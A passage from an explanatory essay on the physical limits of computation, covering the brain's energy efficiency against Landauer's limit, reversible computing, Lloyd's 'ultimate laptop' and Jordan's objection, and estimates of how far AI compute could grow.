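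Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. One of his methods, which adds up what the brain's parts seem to do, gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and he thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough to match the brain. At 10¹⁵, the brain would perform 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, about twice Rubin's peak. At ten erasures per FLOP, its energy use would be 5.8 orders of magnitude above Landauer's limit, or 3.8 to 7.8 across his range.

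Two of the physicists interviewed for the project also expected a wide gap. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel points out that a nerve signalling a leg to kick uses far more energy than the message requires, apparently because such a complicated system needs redundancy. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert expects a neuron passing one bit along its fibre to be very far from the limit. He adds that some biology is very efficient, such as the ribosomes that build proteins in cells.

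Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022), a long essay on LessWrong, argues that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the energy limit for a machine of its size. If he is right, hardware that matches the brain will have little room left to improve, and AI that designs better chips for itself will not quickly get far beyond that point. Eliezer Yudkowsky had put the gap at about six orders of magnitude, which would leave a great deal of room.

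Landauer's textbook limit, *kT* ln 2, is about 0.018 electronvolts at room temperature. Cannell argues that, because of noise, this is enough only for a useless bit that is wrong half the time or takes forever to set. A bit of 0.1 electronvolts is wrong 1% of the time, and a highly reliable one needs about 1 electronvolt, more than 50 times the limit.

Cannell then treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assumes that sending a bit across each tile takes the energy needed for one reliable bit. AI Impacts' *Transmitting fibers in the brain* puts the total length of the brain's wiring at about 850,000 kilometres. If each fibre carries ten bits per second, this rule gives 0.85 watts for the wiring alone.

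Synapses, the connections between neurons, need energy too. Cannell argues that a synapse does something like analogue multiplication of two numbers, using the number of electric charges to represent a number's size. Random variation in the count makes the result less precise, so matching the precision of an 8-bit number takes about 100,000 charges at 0.1 electronvolts each. For the whole brain he gets 0.1 to 1 watt, which he compares with the roughly 10 watts he takes as the brain's power.

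The size of the gap depends very heavily on what counts as an operation. Suppose that the brain has 100 trillion synapses and that each receives a signal every two seconds, which is about Cannell's rate. The brain's 20 watts can then look enormously wasteful or quite thrifty:

| Least work assumed | Least power | How far 20 watts exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Erase one bit per signal | 0.15 microwatts | 130 million times |
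| Erase ten bits per signal, as in a digital FLOP | 1.5 microwatts | 13 million times |
| Multiply with 100,000 charges | 0.08 watts | 250 times |
| The same, plus Cannell's charge for wiring | 0.9 watts | about 20 times |

Nearly all the disagreement is about the step from digital to analogue and the energy used by wiring. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, the 2023 discussion that opened a contest to test the essay, one commenter asked how a brain could be near any limit when each signal across a synapse uses some 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter, the chemical that carries it, and thousands of ions (charged atoms) that the cell must then pump back. Cannell answered that a synapse also stores a value, multiplies by it and adjusts it during learning, and that the number of ions matches what his analogue multiplier needs. That shows the brain is a reasonable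 analogue multiplier, but not that analogue multiplication is the way to get the answer with the least energy.

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil (2023) estimates that multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally need take no more than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analogue version. DaemonicSigil also rejects the claim that reliable bits must give off more heat. A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but a machine that lowers the barrier gradually can recover most of the energy, so only *kT* ln 2 has to leave as heat. The bead experiments support this, because their barriers were much higher than the heat the erasures gave off. Cannell replied that neither conventional computers nor brains recover this energy.

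The longest argument was about the energy used by wiring. Physics sets no minimum energy per kilometre for moving a bit, because moving a bit doesn't erase it. Steven Byrnes, who trained as a physicist, notes in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) that all the data on Earth travels around the Sun every year using almost no energy. He attributes the losses in chips to a voltage mismatch. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal on a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to stand out from the noise. Chips use the higher voltage for both. Since the loss depends on the square of the voltage, their wiring uses around half a million times more energy than the signal requires. Tiny voltage converters or mechanical switches could close the gap in principle, though Byrnes doubts that anyone will mass-produce them soon.

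Another participant, spxtr, worked out a counterexample. If 1 watt of signal is sent into 100 metres of thick coaxial cable, about 0.9 watts turns to heat. The cable can still carry 160 billion bits per second, so each bit loses about 0.06 femtojoules per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), compared with Cannell's lowest figure of 10. A law of thermodynamics would have to hold for the cable too, even though nobody could fit it into a chip or a skull. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, the contest's judge, Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), wrote that he had gone from strongly sympathising with Cannell's view to being much more sceptical. Cannell agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation".

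With that qualifier, part of his argument holds. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* reports calculations by the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin on ion channels, the tiny valves that produce a neuron's electrical pulses. Heat alone can open a channel, so a neuron relies on many of them acting together. A nerve fibre thinner than about 150 to 200 nanometres would hold so few that a single accidental opening could set off a pulse. The brain's thinnest fibres probably already misfire about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would misfire more than 100 times. Evolution seems to have pushed these parts close to their limit, but that limit does not bind an engineer who can use other parts.

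The brain's efficiency also matters less for replacing a person than for running billions of minds, or very fast ones. A machine that had a human's abilities but used a thousand times as much power as a brain would draw 20 kilowatts, or about $2 of electricity an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. But Cannell pointed out that the world's entire power supply, which he put at under 5 terawatts, would run only 250 million such machines.

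### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and a computer can in principle work without erasing any. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from 00, 01 or 10, so the gate erases information about its inputs. A reversible gate gives a different output for every input, so it erases nothing. One such gate leaves bit *a* alone and flips bit *b* if *a* is 1. Applying it twice restores the original pair.

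If *b* starts as 0, this gate copies *a* into it. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, use this to show that a machine can store any number of bits about the world while releasing arbitrarily little heat, provided that it is supplied with blank memory and the energy needed to prepare that memory isn't counted. But blank memory is used up like fuel, and erasing used memory takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy per bit. A reversible computer that fills its memory with intermediate results has only postponed this energy use.

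Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, found a way around this in 1973. The machine computes the answer while keeping every intermediate result, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the whole calculation backwards. Running it backwards undoes the intermediate results, so they don't have to be erased. This takes about twice as long, and a calculation of a billion steps may need room for a billion intermediate results.

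Bennett later showed how a machine can use less of that memory by running for longer. It runs the first half of the calculation, saves its state, runs the second half, then runs the first half backwards to clear the saved state. It can split each half in the same way, so every doubling of the calculation's length triples the running time but adds only one saved state. A calculation of 1,024 steps takes 3¹⁰, or 59,049, steps, about 58 times as long, and needs room for about 11 saved states instead of 1,024.

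Correcting errors also takes energy. An ordinary chip pulls each voltage back to a clean 0 or 1 at every step, which removes noise along with information. In a reversible machine, small errors build up, as Cannell stressed in the prize discussion, and correcting them means erasing the record of what went wrong. The minimum energy needed is small if errors are rare. At one error per million operations, the information-theoretic minimum is about one erased bit per 47,000 operations. Practical error correction would erase more bits and require extra hardware.

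Running a chip faster also uses more energy per operation. A chip that charges a wire suddenly wastes ½*CV*², where *C* is the capacitance and *V* the voltage. If it raises the voltage gradually over a time *t*, which engineers call adiabatic charging, the loss falls to about *CV*² × *RC*/*t*, where *R* is the resistance. According to Hannah Earley, chief technology officer of the British company Vaire Computing, quoted by FirstPrinciples, halving a chip's clock speed cuts its power use to a quarter. Two slow chips then do the work of one fast chip for half the power. By the same rule, a 1,000-fold saving per operation takes 1,000 times as many chips, each running 1,000 times slower. A large population of slow minds could use this saving, but a single fast mind of the kind Vinge imagined could not, because its thoughts have to follow one another.

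Working hardware is at an early stage. Sandia News' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency* describes simulations of adiabatic circuits at Sandia National Laboratories. Vaire has built a test chip, Ice River, which combines reversible logic with gradual voltage changes and recycles energy between clock cycles. Kahn (2025) wrote in Fortune, in a report on the company's first tests, that the technology might halve the electricity needed for many computations. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.77 for a set of capacitors and 1.41 for a circuit that adds numbers, at 500 million cycles per second. If a factor of 1.41 means dividing the energy by 1.41, the adder saves 29%. Science News' *Low power, high tech* reports a similar saving of around 30% over a traditional chip.

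Earley told eeNews Europe that the team had deliberately kept the logic simple, and that a second chip would aim at competitive performance. Vaire was still working on prototypes when she spoke on a 2026 Physics World podcast, *Reversible computing could help solve AI's looming energy crisis*. A saving of 30% is about 0.15 orders of magnitude, and it comes almost entirely from charging wires more gently. At present voltages, the heat that Landauer's limit requires is far too small a share of the total for avoiding it to make a measurable difference. Reversible logic is useful now because it lets a chip recover the charge in its wires. Engineers would have to remove several more orders of magnitude of ordinary waste before Landauer's limit became a reason to use it. Quantum mechanics would still limit the speed of even a perfect reversible computer.

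### Intelligence per joule

A limit on erasures would limit intelligence if each level of intelligence required a minimum number of erasures. Several researchers have tried to connect the two. In 2025 Elija Perrier proposed a ratio of watts to intelligence, scoring intelligence by behaviour. Takahashi and Hayashi prefer two separate measures, both in bits per joule: how much a system learns about the hidden structure of its environment, and how much its actions can influence what it later senses. A system can do well on either measure without the other. A thermostat, for example, may control a room well and learn nothing.

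They derive a ceiling for learning. A system that reuses its memory and returns to a steady state after each round can acquire at most one bit of structure for every *kT* ln 2 of heat, or 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at 300 kelvin. They say that this is far beyond present hardware, and that the measured values depend on the environment and hidden structure the tester chooses. Two systems tested on different tasks therefore cannot be ranked by these values.

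The ceiling is also far higher than the amount there is to learn. A brain with 100 trillion synapses, each storing about five bits (Cannell's estimate), holds 5 × 10¹⁴ bits. Writing all of them at Landauer's limit would take 1.4 microjoules, while running a brain for thirty years takes about 19 billion joules. Nearly all of that energy is used to keep the tissue alive and process signals, and the ceiling on stored bits doesn't usefully limit either.

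In *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, Djordjevic (2026) counts only information that helps a system predict or control what matters to its goals, and divides the gain in this information by the energy the system wastes while learning. Djordjevic objects to counting stored bits because crystals and hurricanes are orderly, and a long random table contains plenty of information, but none of them is intelligent.

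Djordjevic illustrates this with three simple learners. In each of eight rounds, they see two bits, one that determines the right action and one that is irrelevant. The first learner stores the relevant bit and erases 16 bits. The second memorises every combination, which takes 24 erasures and yields the same one useful bit. The third stores only the irrelevant bit, which also takes 16 erasures but yields no useful bits. When he tested them in environments with more irrelevant detail, the first succeeded in all, the second in 54% and the third in none. The first and third learners gave off the same minimum heat, so measuring the power supply could not distinguish them.

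Djordjevic accepts that physics does not determine what counts as useful, so someone still has to decide. His efficiency measure also falls to zero for a trained system that has stopped learning, however capable it is. He therefore measures capability separately, by how often the system succeeds across a range of environments. He cites no law of physics that links this success rate to an amount of energy.

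Better software keeps reducing the computation needed for a given task. Genewein and colleagues estimate a threefold gain from better algorithms each year, and the computation needed to match AlexNet, a leading image-recognition program of 2012, has fallen at the same rate. Some estimates for modern AI models are nearer sixfold. Ten more years at a factor of three would cut the computation needed 59,000-fold, or 4.8 orders of magnitude, without any change in the heat per bit. That is twice the 2.3 orders of magnitude of improvement that Ho and colleagues estimate remain for present chip technology. Landauer's limit would not stop this trend, though it could end well before then for other reasons.

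## The ultimate laptop: the most one kilogram could compute

Landauer's limit concerns the energy that a computer turns into heat. Quantum mechanics adds a limit that depends on how much energy a computer contains, even if none of it escapes. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd, who works on quantum computers at MIT, used this limit to calculate the most that one kilogram of matter occupying one litre could compute. The memory of this "ultimate laptop", as he called it, would look like a thermonuclear explosion, and the machine would perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second on about 10³¹ bits.

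### Why speed takes energy

Physicists call two quantum states orthogonal if a perfect measurement can always tell them apart. A 0 and a 1 have to be distinguishable, so flipping a bit means moving from one state to an orthogonal one. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), proved that such a move takes a minimum time:

time ≥ πħ/2*E* = *h*/4*E*

Here *E* is the system's average energy above its lowest possible energy, *h* is Planck's constant (6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds), and ħ is *h* divided by 2π.

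The proof is short. A quantum state is a combination of states of definite energy. Each has a probability and a phase, which turns like the hand of a clock at a speed proportional to the energy. The system reaches an orthogonal state when all the hands, weighted by their probabilities, cancel out. At that moment the average cosine of their angles is zero, and so is the average sine. Margolus and Levitin use an inequality that holds for any angle *x* from zero upwards:

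cos *x* ≥ 1 − (2/π)(*x* + sin *x*)

If we average this over all the hands and set the average cosine and sine to zero, we get 0 ≥ 1 − (2/π) × (average angle). So on average the hands must have turned by at least π/2, or a quarter of a circle. The average angle after a time *t* is *Et*/ħ, so the minimum time is πħ/(2*E*).

A system with an even chance of having energy 0 or 2*E* reaches this limit exactly. One hand stays still while the other makes half a turn. But such a system only alternates between two states. Margolus and Levitin showed that a system passing through a long series of distinguishable states can reach only half that rate, 2*E*/*h*, so each extra joule adds at most about 3 × 10³³ operations per second.

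Physicists already had a similar limit based on the spread of a system's energy instead of its average. Under that limit alone, a system with little average energy but an enormous spread could have changed arbitrarily fast. The new theorem ruled that out. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies every system that reaches the new limit. A system with some chance of being in each of its possible states, like anything in thermal equilibrium above absolute zero, never reaches it.

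Present chips run far below this limit. An efficient transistor uses 10⁻¹⁶ joules to switch, enough energy to allow 6 × 10¹⁷ flips per second. But a logic gate takes about ten trillionths of a second to respond, which is 6 million times slower.

### Turning the whole kilogram into a computer

Lloyd's next step was to count all the energy in the machine, including the energy of its mass. By Einstein's formula *E* = *mc*², one kilogram contains 8.99 × 10¹⁶ joules. The maximum speed is then:

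4*E*/*h* = 4 × 8.99 × 10¹⁶ ÷ (6.63 × 10⁻³⁴) = 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second

At the slower rate for long series of states, it would be 2.7 × 10⁵⁰.

A designer can use a few fast logic gates or many slow ones without changing the total number of operations per second. If the designer divides the same energy among a thousand times as many gates, each gate gets a thousandth of the energy and runs at a thousandth of the speed.

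Lloyd gives two reasons why real laptops are so much slower. Nearly all their energy is in the mass of their particles, where it does no computing, and they use billions of electrons to hold a single bit. Small quantum computers avoid the second problem. Some store a bit in the spin of one atomic nucleus and flip it as fast as its energy in a magnetic field allows, but that energy is a minute fraction of the nucleus's *mc*². Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, mention that the absorption of light in photosynthesis can also reach the limit.

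Entropy limits the laptop's memory. A system with *W* possible states can store log₂ *W* bits, so Lloyd needed the number of ways to arrange a kilogram's worth of energy inside a litre. Nearly all of these arrangements are hot radiation, because energy can be arranged in far more ways among many particles of light than among a few heavy atoms. He estimated the number with the method cosmologists use for the early universe. If the litre contains only light, its temperature is 5.87 × 10⁸ kelvin, nearly 40 times that of the centre of the Sun, and it can store 2.13 × 10³¹ bits. Other low-mass particles would add a little, but even 10,000 times as many kinds of particle would increase the memory only tenfold.

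Temperature measures roughly how much energy each bit has, and that energy determines how fast the bit can flip. At nearly 600 million kelvin, each bit can flip about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ times per second. The machine would have to control the exact state of the light throughout, whereas the light in a real explosion is random. To someone who did not know the program, the controlled light would still look like heat.

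A less violent version leaves the atoms intact. A kilogram of ordinary matter has about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and electromagnetic forces flipped each bit 10¹⁵ times per second, the kilogram would perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Getting data in and out would still be a serious problem, because reading all 10²⁵ bits at a trillion bits per second would take more than 300,000 years.

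### Bremermann and Bekenstein

Hans Bremermann, a mathematician at Berkeley, had made a rougher estimate in 1962. *On the performance and programming of reversible molecular computers* (2021) gives it as a maximum of *E*/*h* state changes per second for a system with energy *E*. For one kilogram, that is 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ per second, exactly a quarter of Lloyd's figure.

The two-state system described above changes state at a rate of 4*E*/*h*, so the lower number, *E*/*h*, cannot be the maximum for every machine. Margolus and Levitin point out that the earlier limits concerned how fast a system can communicate bits, a different quantity. Lloyd notes that critics accused Bremermann of misinterpreting the uncertainty relation between energy and time. Bremermann had the right order of magnitude, but the later theorem proves the limit.

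The physicist Jacob Bekenstein's limit, from 1981, is on memory. He considered what happens when an object falls into a black hole. The object's entropy disappears from view, while the hole grows and gains entropy of its own. If a small, light object could hold unlimited entropy, dropping it in would lower the total and break the second law of thermodynamics. He concluded that an object of radius *R* and energy *E* can hold at most:

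bits ≤ 2π*RE* ÷ (ħ*c* ln 2)

A one-litre sphere has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, so the Bekenstein bound for the laptop is 1.6 × 10⁴² bits, 75 billion times Lloyd's estimate. The bound applies to anything of that size and energy, whatever it is made of, whereas Lloyd counted the states of a particular substance, hot light. Black holes reach the bound exactly, but no known kind of matter or radiation in a one-litre container comes close.

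### The kilogram as a black hole

The litre-sized laptop is highly parallel. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross ten centimetres, and in that time each bit can flip about 10 billion times. If every step of a calculation depends on a result from the other side of the machine, the laptop wastes nearly all of this speed. Compressing the machine shortens the distance signals must travel, but a kilogram can be compressed only until it becomes a black hole.

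| | One litre | Black hole |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | 6.2 centimetres | 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres |
| Operations per second | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Memory in bits | 2.1 × 10³¹ | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Flips per bit per second | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10³⁴ |
| Flips per bit while a signal crosses | about 10 billion | about 0.2 |

The total speed stays the same because the energy does. The memory shrinks because a smaller space cannot hold long, low-energy waves, so each bit uses more of the total energy. The black hole's memory would fit on about 160 hard drives of 30 terabytes each. With more energy per bit, each bit flips faster, and one flip takes about as long as a signal takes to travel around the hole. Every bit can therefore influence every other within about one operation, which makes the machine as serial as physics allows.

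Ordinary electric forces cannot achieve this. Lloyd calculated that two charged particles, at any distance, take about 215 times as long to perform an operation on each other as light takes to travel between them.

To become a black hole, a kilogram of matter would have to be compressed to less than a five-hundred-billionth of the radius of a proton, which no known technology could do. The black hole would evaporate through Hawking radiation in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, and in that time it could perform at most about 10³² operations. Users would have to read the output from the radiation.

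That is possible only if the radiation carries information about what went into the hole. When Lloyd described the idea in 2001, Hawking had a bet with the physicist John Preskill that the radiation carries no such information. Hawking conceded in 2004, and most physicists now think that the information comes out. Reilly and Lloyd explain that the radiation is completely random for the first half of the hole's life, and that someone can in principle extract results from it only after that. Unscrambling them may be as hard as breaking a good code.

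Errors are an even bigger problem. The number of operations a black hole performs over its lifetime grows with the fourth power of its mass, but its storage grows only with the square. The hole must get rid of the disorder that errors create, but it has room for little of it. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that a one-kilogram hole could tolerate roughly one error in 10¹⁵ operations. A hole with the mass of the Sun would last 2 × 10⁶⁷ years but could tolerate only about one in 10⁷⁶. They conclude that correcting errors appears intractable even for very small holes.

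### Packaging, heat and errors

Lloyd has never suggested that anyone could build the laptop. In *How Fast, How Small, and How Powerful?* (2001), a talk published by the online magazine Edge, he joked about its "packaging problems". Switching it on might destroy Boston. A kilogram of matter converted entirely to energy releases as much as 21 million tonnes of TNT, more than the largest American nuclear test. The radiation in the one-litre laptop would exert over a thousand times the pressure at the centre of the Sun. No material can withstand that, and the kilogram doesn't include the container's mass.

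Even in a perfect container, the machine would have to correct its errors. Correcting an error means getting rid of a bit, as Landauer's limit requires, and at this speed errors accumulate quickly. Lloyd supposed that the machine sends these bits out as radiation at its own temperature. Its surface is so small that it could radiate them fast enough only if it made fewer than one error in 10 billion operations. Even then it would give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun, and would have to take in new energy at the same rate. It would replace its entire *mc*² in less than a nanosecond. Lloyd took this as a clear sign that a real machine would have to run more slowly than the limit.

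Heat is a greater problem for larger machines, because energy fills the volume but heat leaves through the surface. If a computer's width, height and depth all double, the quantum limit on its speed rises eightfold with its volume. A computer that erases bits at every step can run only four times as fast, because its surface area has quadrupled. Reversible computers, which save energy by running slowly, do better. *Engines of Parsimony* (2020) gives a general upper limit for them that grows with the square root of the product of surface area and volume, or about 5.7 times in this example.

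It is unclear whether anyone could program such a machine. Lloyd argues that almost any quantum system can perform any computation if someone can control the interactions between its parts, but this control is hard to achieve. In his example, atomic nuclei colliding in the particle accelerator at Brookhaven have time for about 10,000 operations on 10,000 bits. Physicists can choose what goes into the collision, but it computes only how nuclei collide. A box of light would be even harder to program, because a logic gate needs one bit to change another, and light waves mostly pass through one another without any effect.

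### Jordan's objection

The objections so far suggest that real machines will stay far below 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (2017), Stephen Jordan, then a physicist at the US standards agency NIST, questioned whether energy sets a maximum at all. He accepts the Margolus-Levitin theorem, which gives a minimum time for moving to a distinguishable state, but he objects to inferring from it that every operation takes at least that long.

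In an ordinary computer, each operation leaves the machine in a distinguishable new state, so counting operations is the same as counting new states. Jordan designed a quantum computer in which the two counts differ. It has a clock that records how many steps of the program are complete, and the laws governing the machine link each tick to the next step. Quantum mechanics allows the clock to be at many positions at once, so Jordan starts it as a broad wave that covers as many positions as the program has steps. The wave then moves along the line of positions much as a free particle moves through space.

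For a program of *G* steps, the simplest version of the line has three parts:

1. *G* positions at which the machine does nothing, where the whole wave starts.
2. *G* positions that carry out the program.
3. *G* more positions at which it does nothing, where the wave ends up with the program finished.

When the wave moves forward by one position, it still overlaps almost completely with its previous position, so the machine's state barely changes. The new state is clearly distinguishable from the old one only after the wave has moved by about its own width. Over the whole program, the machine therefore passes through only about three distinguishable states, whether the program has a thousand steps or a trillion. The steps still happen in a fixed order, though the timing of each one is very uncertain.

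Broad waves also have little energy. In Jordan's basic design, a program a million times longer runs a millionth as many steps per second, but its energy falls by a factor of a trillion. The number of steps per second per unit of energy therefore rises a million-fold, and it can rise without limit. The wave spreads out as it travels, so Jordan worked through an example with more padding, in which a measurement at the end shows that the program has finished at least 88% of the time.

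This refutes one reading of the theorem, that no machine with average energy *E* can perform more than 4*E*/*h* logical operations per second. A kilogram still can't pass through more than 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ distinguishable states per second, and the same limit applies to its logical operations if each one produces a distinguishable state.

Jordan's design also has limited speed. It uses little energy, but longer programs run more slowly. Speeding them up at a fixed energy would require ever stronger forces between the parts, and he leaves open whether another design could avoid that. It is also unknown whether such a delicate wave could survive noise. NIST quotes him as saying that the real limits probably come from how densely a machine can pack information and how fast it can send it.

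In a litre of ordinary matter containing 10²⁵ atoms, neighbouring atoms are just under half a nanometre apart, and light crosses that gap in about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ seconds. If each operation needs a signal between two neighbours, the whole litre can perform at most a few times 10⁴² operations per second. This is well above Lloyd's figure of 10⁴⁰ for ordinary matter but 100 million times lower than his figure for the ultimate laptop.

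Later work has mostly supported Jordan's distinction. Sinitsyn (2017), in *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit*, described a single quantum bit that solves a problem faster than the supposed limit by using states that are not fully distinguishable. A review, *Quantum speed limits* (2017), presents Jordan's argument alongside Lloyd's and agrees that a realistic limit needs assumptions about the density and transmission of information. Theorists have also used Lloyd's figure to limit how fast a black hole's internal state can become more complex. But Cottrell and Montero (2017), in *Complexity Is Simple!*, showed that if a large black hole works through its steps one after another, each step changes its state too little for Lloyd's assumption to hold. *Quantum Computational Complexity* (2021) adds that some theoretical models of black holes exceed the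 limit.

Two papers show how weak the energy limit becomes when changes are small or rare. *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search* (2026) examines a quantum search method that changes its state gradually. It reaches a nearly distinguishable state only once, at the end, so the theorem gives no strict limit for the search as a whole. In *A Margolus-Levitin speed limit for observables*, Nasr (2026) proves that the energy needed to change the average result of a measurement in a given time can fall with the square of the change, so making a small change ten times smaller may take only a hundredth of the energy. Reilly and Lloyd still state the old limit on operations as a consequence of the theorem, without discussing Jordan's design.

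### How far present machines are from the limit

A one-gigawatt data centre could power 500,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips at 2,000 watts each, ignoring cooling. At peak, these chips would perform 2.5 × 10²² FLOP per second on 4-bit numbers. If each FLOP takes 100 elementary operations and the equipment weighs 20 kilograms per chip, the data centre performs 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second per kilogram. By the same conversion, a 1.4-kilogram brain would perform 7 × 10¹⁶ operations per second per kilogram, based on Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the whole brain.

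| One kilogram of | Operations per second | Orders of magnitude below the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 34 |
| AI data centre | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 33 |
| Ideal computer that erases a bit per operation and gives off 100 watts | 3.5 × 10²² | 28 |
| Ordinary matter with one bit per atom | 10⁴⁰ | 11 |
| Ultimate laptop | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 0 |

The estimate for the brain is very uncertain. In his Edge talk, Lloyd guessed 10¹⁵ bits per second, a hundred times less than the conversion gives. Reilly and Lloyd count each chemical bond that a human body makes or breaks as an operation, which gives 10²⁰ to 10²² operations per second for the whole body, though most of that chemistry has nothing to do with thinking. None of these estimates would narrow the gap of 34 orders of magnitude by more than a few.

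A gap this large is good evidence that the energy in matter does not limit machines to anywhere near the human level. It is much weaker evidence about what anyone can build. Lloyd's calculation shows that an ordinary one-kilogram computer can't do more than 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, but it doesn't show that any computer can reach that speed. Even a weakly godlike machine might fall far short of it if known physics permits no way to contain or control the ultimate laptop.

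The last 11 orders of magnitude depend on turning matter into radiation and controlling every particle of it. The 17 or so before that depend on reversible computing. If a kilogram of ordinary matter erased one bit in each of its 10⁴⁰ operations per second at room temperature, it would give off about 170 times the power of all the sunlight reaching the Earth. To stay within a data centre's 100 watts per kilogram, it could erase only one bit per 3 × 10¹⁷ operations or so, including any erased to correct errors.

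Without reversible logic, a computer running on the same 100 watts could become about five orders of magnitude faster, enough for a data centre to finish a year's work in under four minutes.

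## An AI industry powered by the whole Sun

Lloyd's laptop sets a limit for one kilogram of hardware. An industry can also build more machines, find more energy to run them and write better software. In February 2025, Davidson and colleagues at Forethought estimated how far all of these could go before physics stopped them, leaving aside laws, politics and other human constraints. They measured growth in effective compute, which is a product:

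effective compute per second = software efficiency × FLOP per joule × watts

The factors multiply, so their orders of magnitude add.

| Source of growth | Starting point | Limit | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | A model that takes 10²⁹ FLOP to train | The best possible learner | 13 |
| Chips | 10¹³ FLOP per joule | 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule | 6 |
| Energy on Earth | 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity | 10–30% of a supply 3,000 times larger | 5 |
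| Energy in space | The limit on Earth | A billion times more | 9 |
| Total | | | 33 |

With less rounding, the figure for chips is 6.5 and the figure for energy on Earth is 5.5, which brings the total to 34. The chip figure is the gap between early-2025 chips and Landauer's limit. Davidson and colleagues call the note rough and say they are less confident than usual in its methods.

### The software row

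The software row has the largest estimated gain and the weakest support. It compares human learning with training, the process in which an AI model adjusts its internal numbers to fit its data. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-6 did not exist at the time, so Davidson and colleagues guessed that training it would take about 10,000 times as much computation as training GPT-4, the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. That gave 10²⁹ FLOP. If each FLOP is equally useful in the model and in the brain, the model needs 100,000 times as much computation to learn as the brain does, so software could become at least five orders of magnitude more efficient.

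They then add 4 to 12 more, because they see no reason the brain should be the best possible learner. People spend only a small part of their lives studying, and much of what they take in teaches them little. Evolution searched blindly for the brain's design, within the constraints of biology. The total is 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It trained the model on 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI calculation) for 90 to 120 days, at an estimated cost of $500 million to $1 billion, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026). GPUs of that generation peak at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. If the run lasted 105 days, or 9 million seconds, and achieved 40% of the peak:

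100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 9,000,000 = 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Using the chips less efficiently could halve this figure, and using 8-bit numbers could double it. Either way, the guess of 10²⁹ was about a hundred times too high. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so raw training compute grew about 50-fold between the two models, not the 5,000-fold that the guess implied. The pattern had already broken with GPT-5, which used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that OpenAI was getting more from extra training after the main run, and that competition left it little time to scale that up.

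Using 10²⁷ instead of 10²⁹ reduces the brain's advantage from five orders of magnitude to three and changes the software row to 7–15, with a midpoint of 11. The figure for the brain is equally uncertain. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second implies that a lifetime's learning takes between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP, which could move the row by two orders of magnitude in either direction.

A bigger problem is that the comparison assumes the model and the person end up with the same abilities. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and hardly any individual could match that. But according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, when GPT-6.2 Astra and five other models were given some of the Epoch AI staff's own work, none met the company's standard for an employee. A lifetime of learning produces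 only one person's expertise, while Astra covers most professions. Training a thousand human specialists would take 1,000 × 10²⁴ = 10²⁷ FLOP, as much as the whole Astra run. Counted this way, the brain has no lead, and only the 4 to 12 remains.

The evidence on data suggests the opposite. People hear and read well under a billion words by adulthood, and recent models train on trillions, so there must be better ways to learn from scarce data. It is unclear whether these would also save computation. Physics sets a maximum for the chip and energy rows, but nobody has calculated the fewest operations that could produce an expert physicist, so the software row is an informed guess about how much waste remains.

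### From seven gigawatts to the Sun

The energy rows are easier to check. When Davidson and colleagues wrote, data centres used 1 to 1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI used 10 to 20% of that, or 0.1 to 0.3% of the total. The world uses about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average, so AI used around 7 gigawatts. If AI's share rises 100-fold and solar power on Earth raises the supply 3,000-fold, AI gets about 2,000 terawatts.

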